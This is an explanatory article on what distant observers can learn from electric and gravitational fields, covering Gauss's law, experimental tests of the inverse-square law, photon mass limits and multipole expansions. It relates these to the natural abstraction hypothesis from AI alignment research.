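# What distant observers can learn from electric and gravitational fields: Gauss's law, multipole moments, screening, and whether they are natural abstractions

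## What can be learned about a charge or a mass from far away?

Electrostatics, the physics of electric charges at rest, and Newtonian gravity, the theory of how masses attract one another, both describe forces that weaken with the square of the distance. They therefore share most of their mathematics, including results about how much an observer can learn about a body from the field around it. For example, an astronomer can predict how the Sun will move among the stars without mapping the inside of each star, because its mass and position are very nearly enough. These results have recently interested people who study whether different minds, human or artificial, will tend to summarise the world in the same way.

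### The inverse-square laws

Coulomb's law gives the force between two small charges $q_1$ and $q_2$ a distance $r$ apart, and Newton's law gives the force between two small masses $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$F = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2}, \qquad F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Each force acts along the line between the two bodies, and $k$ and $G$ are constants of nature. Charge can be positive or negative, and like charges repel while unlike charges attract. Mass has only one sign, and masses always attract each other.

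The electric force is far stronger than gravity, but it is barely noticeable between everyday objects because ordinary matter contains almost equal amounts of positive and negative charge. According to Richard Feynman in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, if two people stood at arm's length and each had one per cent more electrons than protons, the repulsion between them would be enough to lift a weight equal to that of the whole Earth. Most bodies therefore have a total charge close to zero, whereas masses only add, so there is always a total mass for a distant observer to detect through gravity.

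Experiments strongly support the inverse-square law for electric force. Hughes (2005) traces the tests of the exponent in *Lecture 1* of an MIT course on electromagnetism. Henry Cavendish showed in 1773 that it differs from 2 by less than one fiftieth, James Clerk Maxwell later lowered the limit to 1/21,600, and by 1936 Plimpton and Lawton had reached two parts in a billion. Gravity is harder to test because it is so weak. According to *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026), high-precision tests exist only at planetary scales. The best laboratory results, at separations of centimetres, agree with Newton's law to about one part in ten thousand, and a group at the University of Washington has measured the force between two bodies at gaps as small as 52 micrometres.

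Murata and colleagues also connect the exponent to the number of dimensions of space. In three dimensions, the area of a sphere grows as $r^2$, so an influence that spreads out evenly weakens as $1/r^2$. With $n$ more dimensions of the same kind, it would weaken faster, and the gravitational potential energy of two masses would go as $1/r^{1+n}$ instead of $1/r$.

### Field, potential and Laplace's equation

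The electric field at a point is the force per unit charge that would act on a small test charge placed there. Physicists assign it to every point in space, whether or not a test charge is present. The gravitational field is likewise the force per unit mass.

If one set of charges produces a field $\mathbf{E}_1$ and another produces $\mathbf{E}_2$, both together produce $\mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_2$. This is the principle of superposition. Hughes counts it as an assumption separate from Coulomb's law, since a force could obey an inverse-square law between two bodies and still not simply add when there are three. The Feynman Lectures on Physics state that the sum is correct only if each set of charges keeps the positions and motions it had on its own. In a metal or a salt solution, a new charge makes the others move, and the resulting field is the sum for the new arrangement.

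A static field has a further property that makes it much easier to handle. Suppose someone carries a test charge towards a fixed charge $Q$. Any path breaks up into short steps along the radius and short arcs around $Q$. The force points along the radius, so the arcs cost no work, and the total work depends only on the distances at which the path begins and ends. One number at each point is therefore enough to describe the field. That number is the potential, the work per unit charge needed to bring a test charge in from very far away:

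$$V(r) = \frac{kQ}{r}.$$

For a mass $m$ the corresponding potential is $-Gm/r$. The field is the negative gradient of the potential, which means that it points the way the potential falls most steeply and is as strong as the fall is steep. Potentials add as plain numbers, so for a source of any shape, with charge density $\rho$, the potential at a point $\mathbf{x}$ is the sum over its pieces:

$$V(\mathbf{x}) = k\int \frac{\rho(\mathbf{x}')}{|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'|}\,d^3x'.$$

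This formula gives the field produced by a known source. A distant observer has the opposite problem, because they can measure the potential but don't know the density $\rho$.

Outside the source the potential cannot take just any form. The calculus notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the divergence of a point charge's field (its net outflow from a tiny volume, per unit of volume) is zero everywhere except at the charge itself. The check takes one line. Differentiating $1/r$ twice with respect to $x$ gives $(3x^2 - r^2)/r^5$, the same holds for $y$ and $z$, and the three add up to $(3r^2 - 3r^2)/r^5 = 0$. By superposition the result carries over from one charge to any number of them, and in empty space the potential obeys Laplace's equation:

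$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial z^2} = 0.$$

Solutions of Laplace's equation are called harmonic functions. The value of a harmonic function at a point equals its average over any sphere centred there, provided the sphere and its interior are free of charge, so the potential has no local maxima or minima in empty space. An observer who maps the potential over a single closed surface around an isolated source can also work out the potential everywhere beyond that surface, so measurements further out add no information about the source.

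### Three results for a distant observer

The flux of the field through a closed surface determines the total charge or mass inside (Gauss's law). The farther away an observer is, the fewer numbers about the source they need to describe the field to a given accuracy. In matter whose charges can move, those charges rearrange around an added charge and cancel its field almost entirely beyond a short distance.

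Two point charges are enough to show detail fading, and *Effective Quantum Field Theory and SMEFT* (2026) uses them to introduce the idea: close up, the field has two centres, while from far off it looks like that of one charge $q_1 + q_2$. The rate is easy to calculate when the charges are equal. Put them a distance $d$ apart, and measure the potential on the line through them, at a distance $r$ from their midpoint. It exceeds the potential of a single charge $2q$ at the midpoint by the factor

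$$\frac{1}{1 - d^2/4r^2}.$$

At $r = d$, the true potential is a third larger than the single-charge description gives. At $10d$ it is 0.25% larger, and at $100d$ it is 0.0025% larger.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), proposed that most systems can be summarised in this way, since the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The natural abstraction hypothesis begins with this claim about physics and adds that the summaries are the objects and concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same ones. If that is right, an AI system would come to share concepts such as "tree" or "person" with the people instructing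 it, and alignment would be much simpler. Wentworth presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim that still needs testing. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematics proposed to describe them, and either could fail without the other. *Natural Latents* (2025) contains a later version of the mathematics.

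The star example comes from an earlier post of Wentworth's, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from 2020. An astronomer predicting the Sun's path treats the other stars as point masses, and the way mass is spread inside each star does not matter except through its total and the location of its centre. A second version from the same year adds momentum to the list, which the astronomer needs in order to say where the star will be later. In symbols, let $X$ be the full state of the star and $Y$ whatever the astronomer wants to predict. Then $f(X)$ is a good summary if

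$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)),$$

so that someone who already knows $f(X)$ would predict no better for knowing the rest of $X$.

For stars the condition holds very accurately, partly because astronomers can measure distance from the centre of mass. This removes the correction to the potential that would fall off as $1/r^2$, so the leading error comes from the star's flattening and falls off as $1/r^3$. *Is it possible to measure new general relativistic third-body effects* (2018) lists the Sun's radius as $6.957 \times 10^8$ metres and its flattening coefficient $J_2$ as about $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$. The relative error in the potential is at most $J_2$ times the square of the ratio of radius to distance. For a star like the Sun, seen from the distance of the Sun's nearest neighbour (about $4 \times 10^{16}$ metres), this is roughly $7 \times 10^{-23}$. At Mercury's distance it is about $3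 \times 10^{-11}$, but its effect on the orbit accumulates. By the same paper's figures, it turns the long axis of Mercury's orbit by 31 thousandths of an arcsecond per century.

Wentworth usually attributes such summaries to noise. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he argues that noise in the variables between two far-apart systems wipes out the fine detail passing from one to the other. Chaos can also wipe out detail within a system. When balls bounce around in a box, all trace of their starting positions is soon lost, while their number and total energy stay the same.

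The physics of the star example contains neither. The space between the star and the Sun is nearly empty, and the potential there obeys Laplace's equation, which has no random term. The effect of the flattening gets weaker with distance but never disappears. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2018) explains that, for charges, a faraway observer who measures how the potential varies with distance and direction can recover the coefficients that describe the source and, with accurate enough measurements, even the source's size.

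Instrument noise could still hide the detail, since no real telescope or balance would register an effect of seven parts in $10^{23}$. But the cut-off would then depend on the observer's equipment, and two astronomers with different equipment would have reason to keep different summaries. That is awkward for the hypothesis that many kinds of mind should share the same summaries.

### What "exact" can mean

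It is common to call the point-mass description of a star exact, or exact far away, and the word covers three separate properties.

A summary of a source is lossless if knowing more about the source would not help any outside observer, near or far, predict its field better. The mass and the position of the centre are a lossless summary of a perfectly spherical star, because a point of the same mass at the centre would produce the same field everywhere outside the star. They are not enough for an irregular body, whose lossless summary may need infinitely many numbers.

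A summary may be exact only in the limit, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. Describing two charges as a single charge is a short summary of this kind, and it is slightly wrong at every finite distance.

A source can also be summarized by a single number that stays the same however the source rearranges itself, such as its total charge. As long as no charge crosses a closed surface around the source, the electric flux through that surface is the same whether the charges inside sit still, spread out or collapse to a point. This holds even if the surface lies right up against the charges. The flux gives the total charge exactly, but the total charge leaves most of the field unspecified.

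An object's total charge can be measurable from far away without being enough to predict the field there. For example, a neutral molecule with positive charge at one end and negative charge at the other has a total charge of exactly zero, which the flux confirms at any distance. Using only that total, an observer would wrongly predict no field. The error in volts per metre tends to zero far away, but it is 100 per cent of the true field at every distance. This cannot happen with gravity, because ordinary masses cannot cancel, which may be one reason the star looks like such a clean example.

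### Typical or special

Physicists use distant fields to introduce a more general method. Ivanov's (2026) *GGI Lectures on Large-Scale Structure Perturbation Theory (Effective Field Theory)* begins with the field of a distant charge distribution and then turns to fluids. In a fluid, the mass density, the velocity and three coefficients (the speed of sound and two viscosities) play the role of the total charge and its first corrections. Air and tar obey the same equations with different values of the coefficients. This suggests that the pattern is widespread, though Ivanov calls the electrostatic case "too simple" because nothing in it moves.

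The inverse-square law also depends on the photon, the particle that carries the electric force, having no mass. If it had one, the force would die away exponentially beyond a certain length. *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits* (2008) reports a best laboratory limit that puts this length above about 20,000 kilometres. The weak nuclear force, whose carriers are heavy, does die away like this, over a distance far smaller than an atom. Superposition is a separate assumption, which holds only if the fields are linear. It is unclear whether other things in the world can usually be summarised as neatly as a source can by its total charge and a few further numbers, or whether that summary is neat because the fields happen to be static, massless and linear.

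## Why does the field around a body reveal its total charge exactly?

The flux through a closed surface is the field's perpendicular component, added up over the whole surface. Gauss's law states that this flux is proportional to the charge inside. It follows from Coulomb's law and superposition, because the area of a sphere grows with distance exactly as fast as the field of a point charge weakens.

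### From the inverse square to Gauss's law

Start with one point charge $q$ inside a closed surface, and draw a narrow cone with its tip at the charge. The cone's solid angle is the area it cuts from a sphere of radius 1 centred on the tip, so all directions together make up $4\pi$. A cone of small solid angle $d\Omega$ cuts an area $r^2\,d\Omega$ from a sphere of radius $r$. If the surface leans at an angle $\theta$ to that sphere, the cone cuts a larger patch from it, of area $r^2\,d\Omega/\cos\theta$. But the lean also reduces the perpendicular component of the field, to $(kq/r^2)\cos\theta$. The flux through the patch is therefore

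$$\frac{kq}{r^2}\cos\theta \times \frac{r^2\,d\Omega}{\cos\theta} = kq\,d\Omega.$$

Both the distance and the angle cancel, and adding up all the cones gives $4\pi kq$. If the surface has dents, a cone may leave it, re-enter and leave again. Exits count as positive and entries as negative, so one exit always remains. A cone from a charge outside the surface enters as often as it leaves and contributes nothing. By superposition, the total flux for any number of charges is

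$$\Phi = 4\pi k\,Q_{\text{inside}}.$$

The same steps for gravity give $-4\pi G M_{\text{inside}}$, with a minus sign because the field points inwards.

This derivation does not depend on where the charge sits inside the surface. Suppose a charge moves from the centre of a sphere to nine tenths of the way to its surface. The field becomes 100 times stronger at the nearest point of the sphere and falls to 28% of its original strength at the farthest point, but the total flux through the sphere stays the same.

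To get the law at a single point, apply it to a tiny box and divide by the box's volume. The flux per unit volume is the divergence of the field, so

$$\nabla\cdot\mathbf{E} = 4\pi k\rho, \qquad \nabla^2 V = -4\pi k\rho.$$

The equation on the right comes from writing the field as the negative gradient of the potential, and it becomes Laplace's equation wherever the density $\rho$ is zero. In empty space, as much field flows out of each small volume as flows in. Two surfaces around the same body therefore have the same flux if there is no charge between them, even if one fits the body tightly and the other is a light-year across.

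### Spherical shells

Newton proved that a uniform spherical shell attracts outside bodies as if all its mass were at its centre, and that it exerts no force on anything inside it. Gauss's law gives a short proof. Suppose a shell of radius $a$ has total charge $Q$ spread evenly over it. By symmetry, the field must point along the radius and have the same strength $E$ everywhere on a concentric sphere of radius $r$, so the flux through that sphere is $4\pi r^2 E$. If $r$ is greater than $a$, the sphere encloses the whole charge and $E = kQ/r^2$, the field of a point charge. If $r$ is less than $a$, the sphere encloses no charge and $E = 0$.

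Cones also explain the result inside the shell. *History, mathematics and physics* (Falconer, 2026) gives Henry Cavendish's 1771 argument in modern terms. A narrow double cone through any interior point cuts the shell in two patches, one on each side. The farther patch is larger in proportion to the square of its distance, but its force per unit of charge is weaker in the same proportion, so the two patches pull equally hard in opposite directions.

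A solid ball is a set of nested shells, so the result applies to any star whose density depends only on the distance from its centre. The star's mass and the position of its centre therefore determine the gravitational field outside it exactly.

A force that grew in proportion to the separation between two masses, as if springs joined them, would also have this outside property. The total force on a test mass would depend only on a body's total mass and centre of mass, whatever its shape. Those few numbers would be a lossless summary even of an irregular asteroid, which they are not under Newton's law. But the force inside a shell would no longer be zero, and the flux would no longer measure the mass inside a surface.

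### One number from a whole surface

Gauss's law gives only the total charge inside the surface, and the observer must measure the field over the whole surface to find it. A strong field at one point could come from a small charge nearby or a large one farther away. It could also come from a charge outside the surface, which changes the field at individual points but adds nothing to the total flux.

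Symmetry removes the need for most of these readings, as it does for the shell. Distance also helps, because a single distant reading approximates the total that readings over the full surface give exactly. Suppose an observer measures the field at a distance $r$ from the supposed centre of a body and calculates the charge as $r^2E/k$. If the charge is really a point lying a distance $d$ closer to the observer along the same line, the result is 23% too high at $r = 10d$ and 2% too high at $r = 100d$. The pattern of readings over the full surface also contains information about how the charge is arranged, which the higher moments describe.

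The gravitational flux gives only the product $GM$, so observers also need to know $G$ to find $M$. Falconer explains that eighteenth-century astronomers knew the planets' relative masses but could not get absolute masses from orbits alone. They first had to weigh the Earth against something of known mass. Cavendish did this in the laboratory in 1798 and found the Earth to be 5.448 times as dense as water. According to Murata and colleagues, $G$ is now known to about one part in $10^5$. A mass in kilograms calculated from an orbit can be no more accurate than that.

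### Flux and the conservation of charge

Suppose that some of the charge inside a surface could simply vanish. The flux through every surface around it would have to drop at the same instant, including through one a light-year away, and special relativity rules out an influence that fast. As *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits* explains, Gauss's law and relativity together therefore require charge to be conserved locally. It can leave a region only by flowing across the boundary:

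$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\mathbf{J} = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{J}$ is the electric current per unit area. This is why the total charge remains a good summary through any chemical reaction, explosion or radioactive decay, as long as nothing charged escapes. Ogievetsky and Polubarinov, and independently Weinberg, found that relativity and a massless photon are enough to derive the conservation law. If the photon does have a mass, charge may still be conserved, but their argument no longer requires it.

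In Newton's theory of gravity, conservation of mass is a separate assumption. The theory sets no limit on how fast changes in the field spread, so its equations would allow mass to vanish and the field to change everywhere at once.

The derivation of Gauss's law from Coulomb's law covers only charges at rest. Physicists take the law to hold for moving charges too, as one of Maxwell's equations, but that requires separate evidence, some of which comes from atoms. The electron in hydrogen moves at less than one per cent of the speed of light, while the innermost electrons of sulphur move at more than ten per cent. Both kinds of atom are neutral, which would be a remarkable coincidence if a charge's flux depended on its speed.

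### How neutral is ordinary matter?

Bressi, Carugno and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the neutrality of matter by acoustic means in a spherical resonator*, filled a spherical capacitor with sulphur hexafluoride gas and applied an oscillating electric field. Molecules with even a slight net charge would have moved back and forth with the field and produced sound. They found that the charges of the proton and the electron differ in size by at most about $10^{-21}$ of the electron's charge. The same limit applies to the neutron's charge if charge is conserved when a neutron decays. Bressi and colleagues also reviewed earlier measurements by this method and found them incorrect.

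Tests on neutrons agree. *How Charged Can Neutrinos Be?* (2025) quotes a neutron charge of $(-0.4 \pm 1.1) \times 10^{-21}$ times the electron's. A newer technique levitates microspheres with light and measures the charge of each one. *A background-free optically levitated charge sensor* (2021) reports a limit of $2.6 \times 10^{-19}$ on the proton–electron difference from three such spheres. This limit is weaker than the gas result, but the method can still be improved.

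These limits apply to matter with equal numbers of protons and electrons, but a real object can easily carry a few extra electrons. *Laboratory constraint on the electric charge of the neutron and the neutrino* (2024) also stresses that exact neutrality is an interpretation, not a direct observation. The limits are still tight enough that, in the star example, an astronomer can ignore any charge built into the atoms themselves. If every hydrogen atom carried a charge $10^{-21}$ times the electron's, the electric repulsion between two clouds of hydrogen would be about a millionth of their gravitational attraction.

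### Testing the law with charged shells

Cavendish used the shell theorem to test Coulomb's law. He connected a metal globe by a wire to a larger conducting shell around it, electrified them, and looked for charge on the globe. If the force follows an inverse-square law exactly, there is no field inside the shell to drive charge along the wire. With any other power, some charge would flow to or from the globe. Checking for zero charge is much more sensitive than measuring a force at several distances. According to Falconer, Coulomb's own 1785 experiment had only three data points, all close together.

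A zero inside one shell does not quite prove the law, however. Write the potential of a unit charge as $f(r)/r$, where $f$ is constant for Coulomb's law. Falconer shows that the field vanishes throughout a shell of radius $a$ if

$$f'(a+p) = f'(a-p)$$

for every distance $p$ from the centre smaller than $a$. Any function $f'$ that is symmetric about $r = a$ passes this test, including $\cos(r-a)$. Only when the condition holds for shells of every radius must $f'$ be constant, which leaves the inverse-square force. James Clerk Maxwell, who repeated the experiment with one size of shell, avoided the problem by assuming that the force was some power of the distance. The loophole is not very worrying. A law that exploited it would need a special length built into it that happened to match the radius of the experimenter's shell, and later experimenters used other sizes.

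In 1936, Plimpton and Lawton improved greatly on Maxwell's result using shells with radii of 0.61 and 0.76 metres. They put the detector inside and applied a slowly alternating voltage, which avoided stray effects that interfere with measurements at a steady voltage. *Constraining hidden photons via atomic force microscope measurements and the Plimpton-Lawton experiment* (2020) puts their galvanometer's accuracy at about a microvolt, and they detected no voltage between the shells.

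Williams, Faller and Hill made a much more precise test in 1971, using a high-frequency voltage and nested conducting shells, the largest more than a metre in radius. The shells were icosahedra, with twenty flat faces each, rather than spheres. In a four-shell test like theirs, the experimenter holds a known voltage between the two outer shells and looks for any voltage between the two inner ones. *Probing Minicharged Particles with Tests of Coulomb's Law* (2009) gives the precision as about two parts in $10^{16}$ of the applied voltage. For a force proportional to $1/r^{2+\alpha}$, Williams, Faller and Hill found $\alpha = (2.7 \pm 3.1) \times 10^{-16}$, which is consistent with zero.

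Sources disagree about whether anyone has improved on this. Physics World credits Richard Crandall of Reed College with the last significant test, in 1983, to about one part in $10^{17}$. *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits* describes the 1971 result as unsurpassed in the substantiated laboratory literature. The Particle Data Group's *γ (photon)* (2025), a critical listing of published measurements, also rates it the best secure limit by this method, so the 1971 figure seems safer to rely on. *Testing non-classical theories of electromagnetism with ion interferometry* proposes sending ions through a conducting shell to look for a field inside, with nearly 100 times better sensitivity to a photon mass. The 2025 listing includes no result from such an experiment.

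Strictly, shell experiments test Gauss's law rather than the inverse-square law, as *A Mass for the Dual Photon* (2022) points out. The paper describes a hypothetical change to electromagnetism that these experiments could not easily detect because it would preserve Gauss's law. They are still the right test of whether the total charge can be measured from outside, because that depends on Gauss's law.

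### Limits on the photon's mass

Physicists now usually express a possible failure of Coulomb's law as a mass for the photon. The potential of a charge would then fall as $e^{-\mu r}/r$, where $1/\mu$ is a length that gets shorter as the mass gets larger. *Past, Present, and Possible Future Limits on the Photon Rest Mass* gives the resulting voltage between two concentric shells of radii $a$ and $b$, as a fraction of the voltage applied to the outer one:

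$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{\mu^2(a^2-b^2)}{6}.$$

The effect grows with the square of the apparatus's size, so an experimenter needs either extreme precision or a very large apparatus. For shells about a metre in radius, with $1/\mu$ at the 1971 limit of 20,000 kilometres, the fraction is about $4 \times 10^{-16}$.

The solar wind provides a test for photon mass on an enormous scale. The wind carries the Sun's magnetic field outwards, and if the photon had a mass, maintaining that field would require an extra electric current, which would accelerate the wind. Spacecraft data out to Pluto's orbit limit any such acceleration, and the Particle Data Group accepts the resulting upper limit of $10^{-18}$ electronvolts on the photon's mass. This puts $1/\mu$ above $2 \times 10^{11}$ metres, or 1.3 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

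Fast radio bursts, brief flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies, provide an independent check. A massive photon would travel more slowly at low frequencies, so those waves would arrive late. Gas along the way also delays them, and astronomers have to subtract its effect. In *Photon rest mass from localized fast radio bursts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained a limit of about $4.8 \times 10^{-51}$ kilograms ($2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ electronvolts), which is a few times tighter than the laboratory limit but much weaker than the one from the solar wind. Arguments from the galaxy's magnetic field would lower the limit to around $10^{-27}$ electronvolts, but they rest on unconfirmed assumptions about the balance of energy in the galaxy.

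All of these limits assume that the photon's mass is the same everywhere. Gruzinov, Hook and Huang (2026), in *The universe as a superconductor*, consider a photon that gets its mass from a new field filling space, much as photons behave as if they had mass inside a superconductor. A strong enough magnetic field destroys superconductivity, and it could switch off this mass in the same way. For some values of the theory's parameters, the Earth's magnetic field would be enough, so no unshielded experiment on Earth could detect the mass. In the most extreme case, even the weak fields between galaxies switch it off, and the mass in a perfect vacuum could be as large as 0.3 million electronvolts, more than half the mass of an electron.

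This requires a new particle with an extraordinarily small electric charge, and there is no evidence that one exists. Gruzinov and colleagues suggest repeating the shell test in space or inside a large magnetic shield. Gauss's law would still hold where the mass is zero, so their idea is consistent with what observers on Earth have found, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the law holds equally well everywhere.

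### Testing gravity at short range

Gravity has no equivalent of a metal shell in which charges move to cancel the field, so experimenters measure the force itself. *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (Lee, Adelberger and colleagues, 2020) describes the University of Washington group's test down to 52 micrometres, mentioned earlier. The group hung a thin platinum disk from a wire and rotated a second disk close beneath it. Both disks had patterns of holes that repeated 18 and 120 times around the circle. As the lower disk turned, gravity twisted the upper one back and forth at rates the experimenters knew in advance. A gold-coated metal membrane between the disks, a hundredth of a millimetre thick, blocked electric forces.

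The group compared the twisting with a potential of the form

$$V(r) = -\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r}\left(1 + \beta e^{-r/\lambda}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of an extra force relative to gravity and $\lambda$ is its range. Newton's law alone fitted the data very well. With 95% confidence, any extra force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 micrometres.

Colliders test gravity at shorter distances, but indirectly. If space had two extra dimensions, gravity would strengthen more quickly at small separations, and some collisions at the Large Hadron Collider would appear to lose energy as gravitons escaped. Murata and colleagues conclude from the absence of such events that this quicker strengthening could begin only below about 4 micrometres. This limit applies only to that theory, whereas the Washington experiment measures the force directly.

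### What a small failure would do

A short-range failure of the kind Lee and colleagues looked for would hardly affect a distant observer. One metre from a small mass, an extra force with a range of 38.6 micrometres is weaker than gravity by a factor of more than $10^{10{,}000}$, so the total mass would still determine the field there.

A change in the exponent would affect the field at every distance, but only slightly. The flux through a sphere of radius $r$ around a charge $q$ would be $4\pi kq/r^{\alpha}$, so it would vary with $r$. Take $\alpha = 6 \times 10^{-16}$, close to the upper end of the 1971 result, and suppose that it applied at all distances. Between one metre and the nearest star, the apparent charge would fall by about two parts in $10^{14}$, which is too little to give any observer a practical reason to change their summary.

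A photon mass could be just as hard to detect in the laboratory and far more damaging. The flux through a sphere around a point charge would be

$$\Phi = 4\pi kq\,(1+\mu r)\,e^{-\mu r}.$$

If $1/\mu$ equaled the solar-wind limit, the flux at the Earth's radius would be too small by only five parts in $10^{10}$. The flux would be 74% of the expected value at a distance of $1/\mu$, and only 0.05% at ten times that distance. For a charged body on the Earth, the total charge would be an excellent summary of the field as far as the Moon. The flux would already be about 17% too small at the distance of the Sun, and at the nearest star the total charge would be useless as a summary of the field.

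The arrangement of the charge would also matter. From outside, a uniform shell of radius $a$ would look like a point charge with about $1 + \mu^2a^2/6$ times the shell's true charge. If charge spread outwards inside a body, the field far away would change even though no charge had left the body. *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits* describes the effect as a "pseudo-charge" spread through space, with a density proportional to the potential. An observer could restore Gauss's law by including the pseudo-charge in the total, but would then have to know the potential everywhere inside the surface, so measurements from outside would no longer be enough.

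## How many numbers describe the field at a given distance?

To predict the field at each point around a source, an observer needs to know the total charge and something about where in the source it lies. The multipole expansion supplies this information in order of importance, by expressing the potential outside the source as a sum of terms that fall off as $1/r$, $1/r^2$, $1/r^3$ and so on. The coefficients are the multipole moments, and an observer can stop the sum once the remaining terms are too small to matter.

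### Expanding the inverse distance

Choose an origin in or near the source. Let a piece of charge sit at $\mathbf{x}'$, a distance $r'$ from the origin, and the observer at $\mathbf{x}$, a distance $r$ from it, with an angle $\gamma$ between the two directions. By the law of cosines, with $t = r'/r$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'|} = \frac{1}{r}\left(1 - 2t\cos\gamma + t^2\right)^{-1/2}.$$

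If the observer is farther from the origin than the charge is, $t$ is less than 1 and the right-hand side has an expansion in powers of $t$. The binomial series $(1+x)^{-1/2} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{3}{8}x^2 - \dots$, with $x = t^2 - 2t\cos\gamma$, gives

$$\frac{1}{|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'|} = \frac{1}{r}\left[1 + t\cos\gamma + t^2\,\frac{3\cos^2\gamma - 1}{2} + \dots\right] = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\frac{r'^{\,l}}{r^{l+1}}\,P_l(\cos\gamma).$$

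The functions $P_l$ are the Legendre polynomials, and the brackets show the first three of them. Multiplying by $k\rho$ and adding up over the source gives the potential:

$$V(\mathbf{x}) = k\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\frac{M_l(\mathbf{n})}{r^{l+1}}, \qquad M_l(\mathbf{n}) = \int \rho(\mathbf{x}')\,r'^{\,l}\,P_l(\cos\gamma)\,d^3x',$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction from the origin to the observer. Written out, the first terms are

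$$V = k\left(\frac{Q}{r} + \frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{r^2} + \frac{\sum_{ij} n_i n_j Q_{ij}}{r^3} + \dots\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the total charge, or monopole. The dipole is the vector $\mathbf{p} = \int \rho\,\mathbf{x}'\,d^3x'$, and the quadrupole is the array

$$Q_{ij} = \int \rho\left(\tfrac{3}{2}x'_i x'_j - \tfrac{1}{2}r'^2\delta_{ij}\right)d^3x',$$

in which $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Some textbooks define the quadrupole to be twice as large, as the lecture notes *Multipole Expansion* point out, and put a compensating half in the formula for the potential.

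The names come from simple arrangements of charge. Two opposite charges make a dipole. Four charges of alternating sign at the corners of a square have no total charge and no dipole, so their distant potential starts with the quadrupole term. Eight alternating charges at the corners of a cube have no quadrupole either, so their potential starts at degree 3. If each charge has size $q$ and neighboring charges are $s$ apart, the potential of a single charge at distance $10s$ is $0.1$ in units of $kq/s$. At the same distance, the leading term is at most $0.01$ for the pair, $0.0015$ for the square and $0.0003$ for the cube.

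### Counting the moments

$M_l$ depends on the observer's direction, but a short list of numbers fixes it for all directions at once. The dipole has three components. The quadrupole is a symmetric 3 × 3 array, which would normally have six independent entries, but the three on the diagonal always add up to zero, so only five are independent. (The combination that drops out measures how far the charge spreads from the origin in all directions together, which has no effect on the exterior field.)

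The same thing happens at every degree. A symmetric array with $l$ indices has $(l+1)(l+2)/2$ independent entries, and the zero-sum conditions remove $l(l-1)/2$ of them. This leaves $2l+1$, so the number of moments up to degree $p$ is

$$1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + (2p+1) = (p+1)^2.$$

### How large can the error be?

Suppose the observer keeps all the moments up to degree $p$ and ignores the rest. To limit the error, first note that no Legendre polynomial exceeds 1 in size. The expression in the expansion factorises as

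$$1 - 2t\cos\gamma + t^2 = (1 - te^{i\gamma})(1 - te^{-i\gamma}),$$

and the inverse square root of each factor is a power series with positive coefficients. $P_l(\cos\gamma)$ is therefore a sum of cosines of multiples of $\gamma$, all with positive coefficients. Such a sum is largest at $\gamma = 0$, where every cosine equals 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the whole series is just $1/(1-t) = 1 + t + t^2 + \dots$, which means that $P_l(1) = 1$.

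Now let the source lie within a distance $a$ of the origin, and let $A$ be its total absolute charge, counting negative charge as positive. Then $|M_l|$ is at most $A a^l$. In units where $k = 1$, the ignored terms add up to at most

$$\sum_{l=p+1}^{\infty}\frac{A a^l}{r^{l+1}} = \frac{A}{r}\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^{p+1}\left[1 + \frac{a}{r} + \frac{a^2}{r^2} + \dots\right] = \frac{A}{r-a}\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^{p+1}.$$

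The bracket is a geometric series with sum $r/(r-a)$, which gives the last step.

The bound does not depend on the number of charges, so three charges and $10^{23}$ charges have the same worst case if $A$ and $a$ are the same. No one can improve the bound without knowing more about the source, because the error for a single point charge $A$ at distance $a$ from the origin equals the bound when the observer is in the same direction as the charge. The expansion of the field converges at the same rate as that of the potential, but taking the gradient multiplies the radial part of the degree-$l$ term by $(l+1)/r$, so the errors are somewhat larger at high degree.

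### An example with two charges

Put a charge $+2q$ at $z = a$ and a charge $-q$ at $z = -a$. On the positive $z$ axis the exact potential is

$$V = \frac{2q}{r-a} - \frac{q}{r+a}.$$

The moments along the axis are $M_l = 2qa^l - q(-a)^l$, which is $qa^l$ for even $l$ and $3qa^l$ for odd $l$. At $r = 10a$, the first four terms are 0.1, 0.03, 0.001 and 0.0003, in units of $q/a$. The total absolute charge, which sets the bound, is $3q$.

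| Highest degree kept | Potential at 10a | Error at 10a | Bound at 10a | Potential at 100a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0313 | 0.0333 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.0103 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.00031 | 0.00033 | 0.010301 |
| 3 | 0.1313 | 0.000013 | 0.000033 | 0.01030103 |
| Exact | 0.131313… | | | 0.0103010301… |

At $10a$ each extra degree adds roughly one correct digit, and at $100a$ it adds roughly two. The total charge alone gives a potential 24% too low at $10a$ and 2.9% too low at $100a$.

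These figures are for one direction. On the negative $z$ axis, the odd terms change sign. The true potential at $10a$ is then 0.0707, and the total charge alone overestimates it by 41%. On the plane halfway between the charges, the odd terms vanish and the error is 0.5%.

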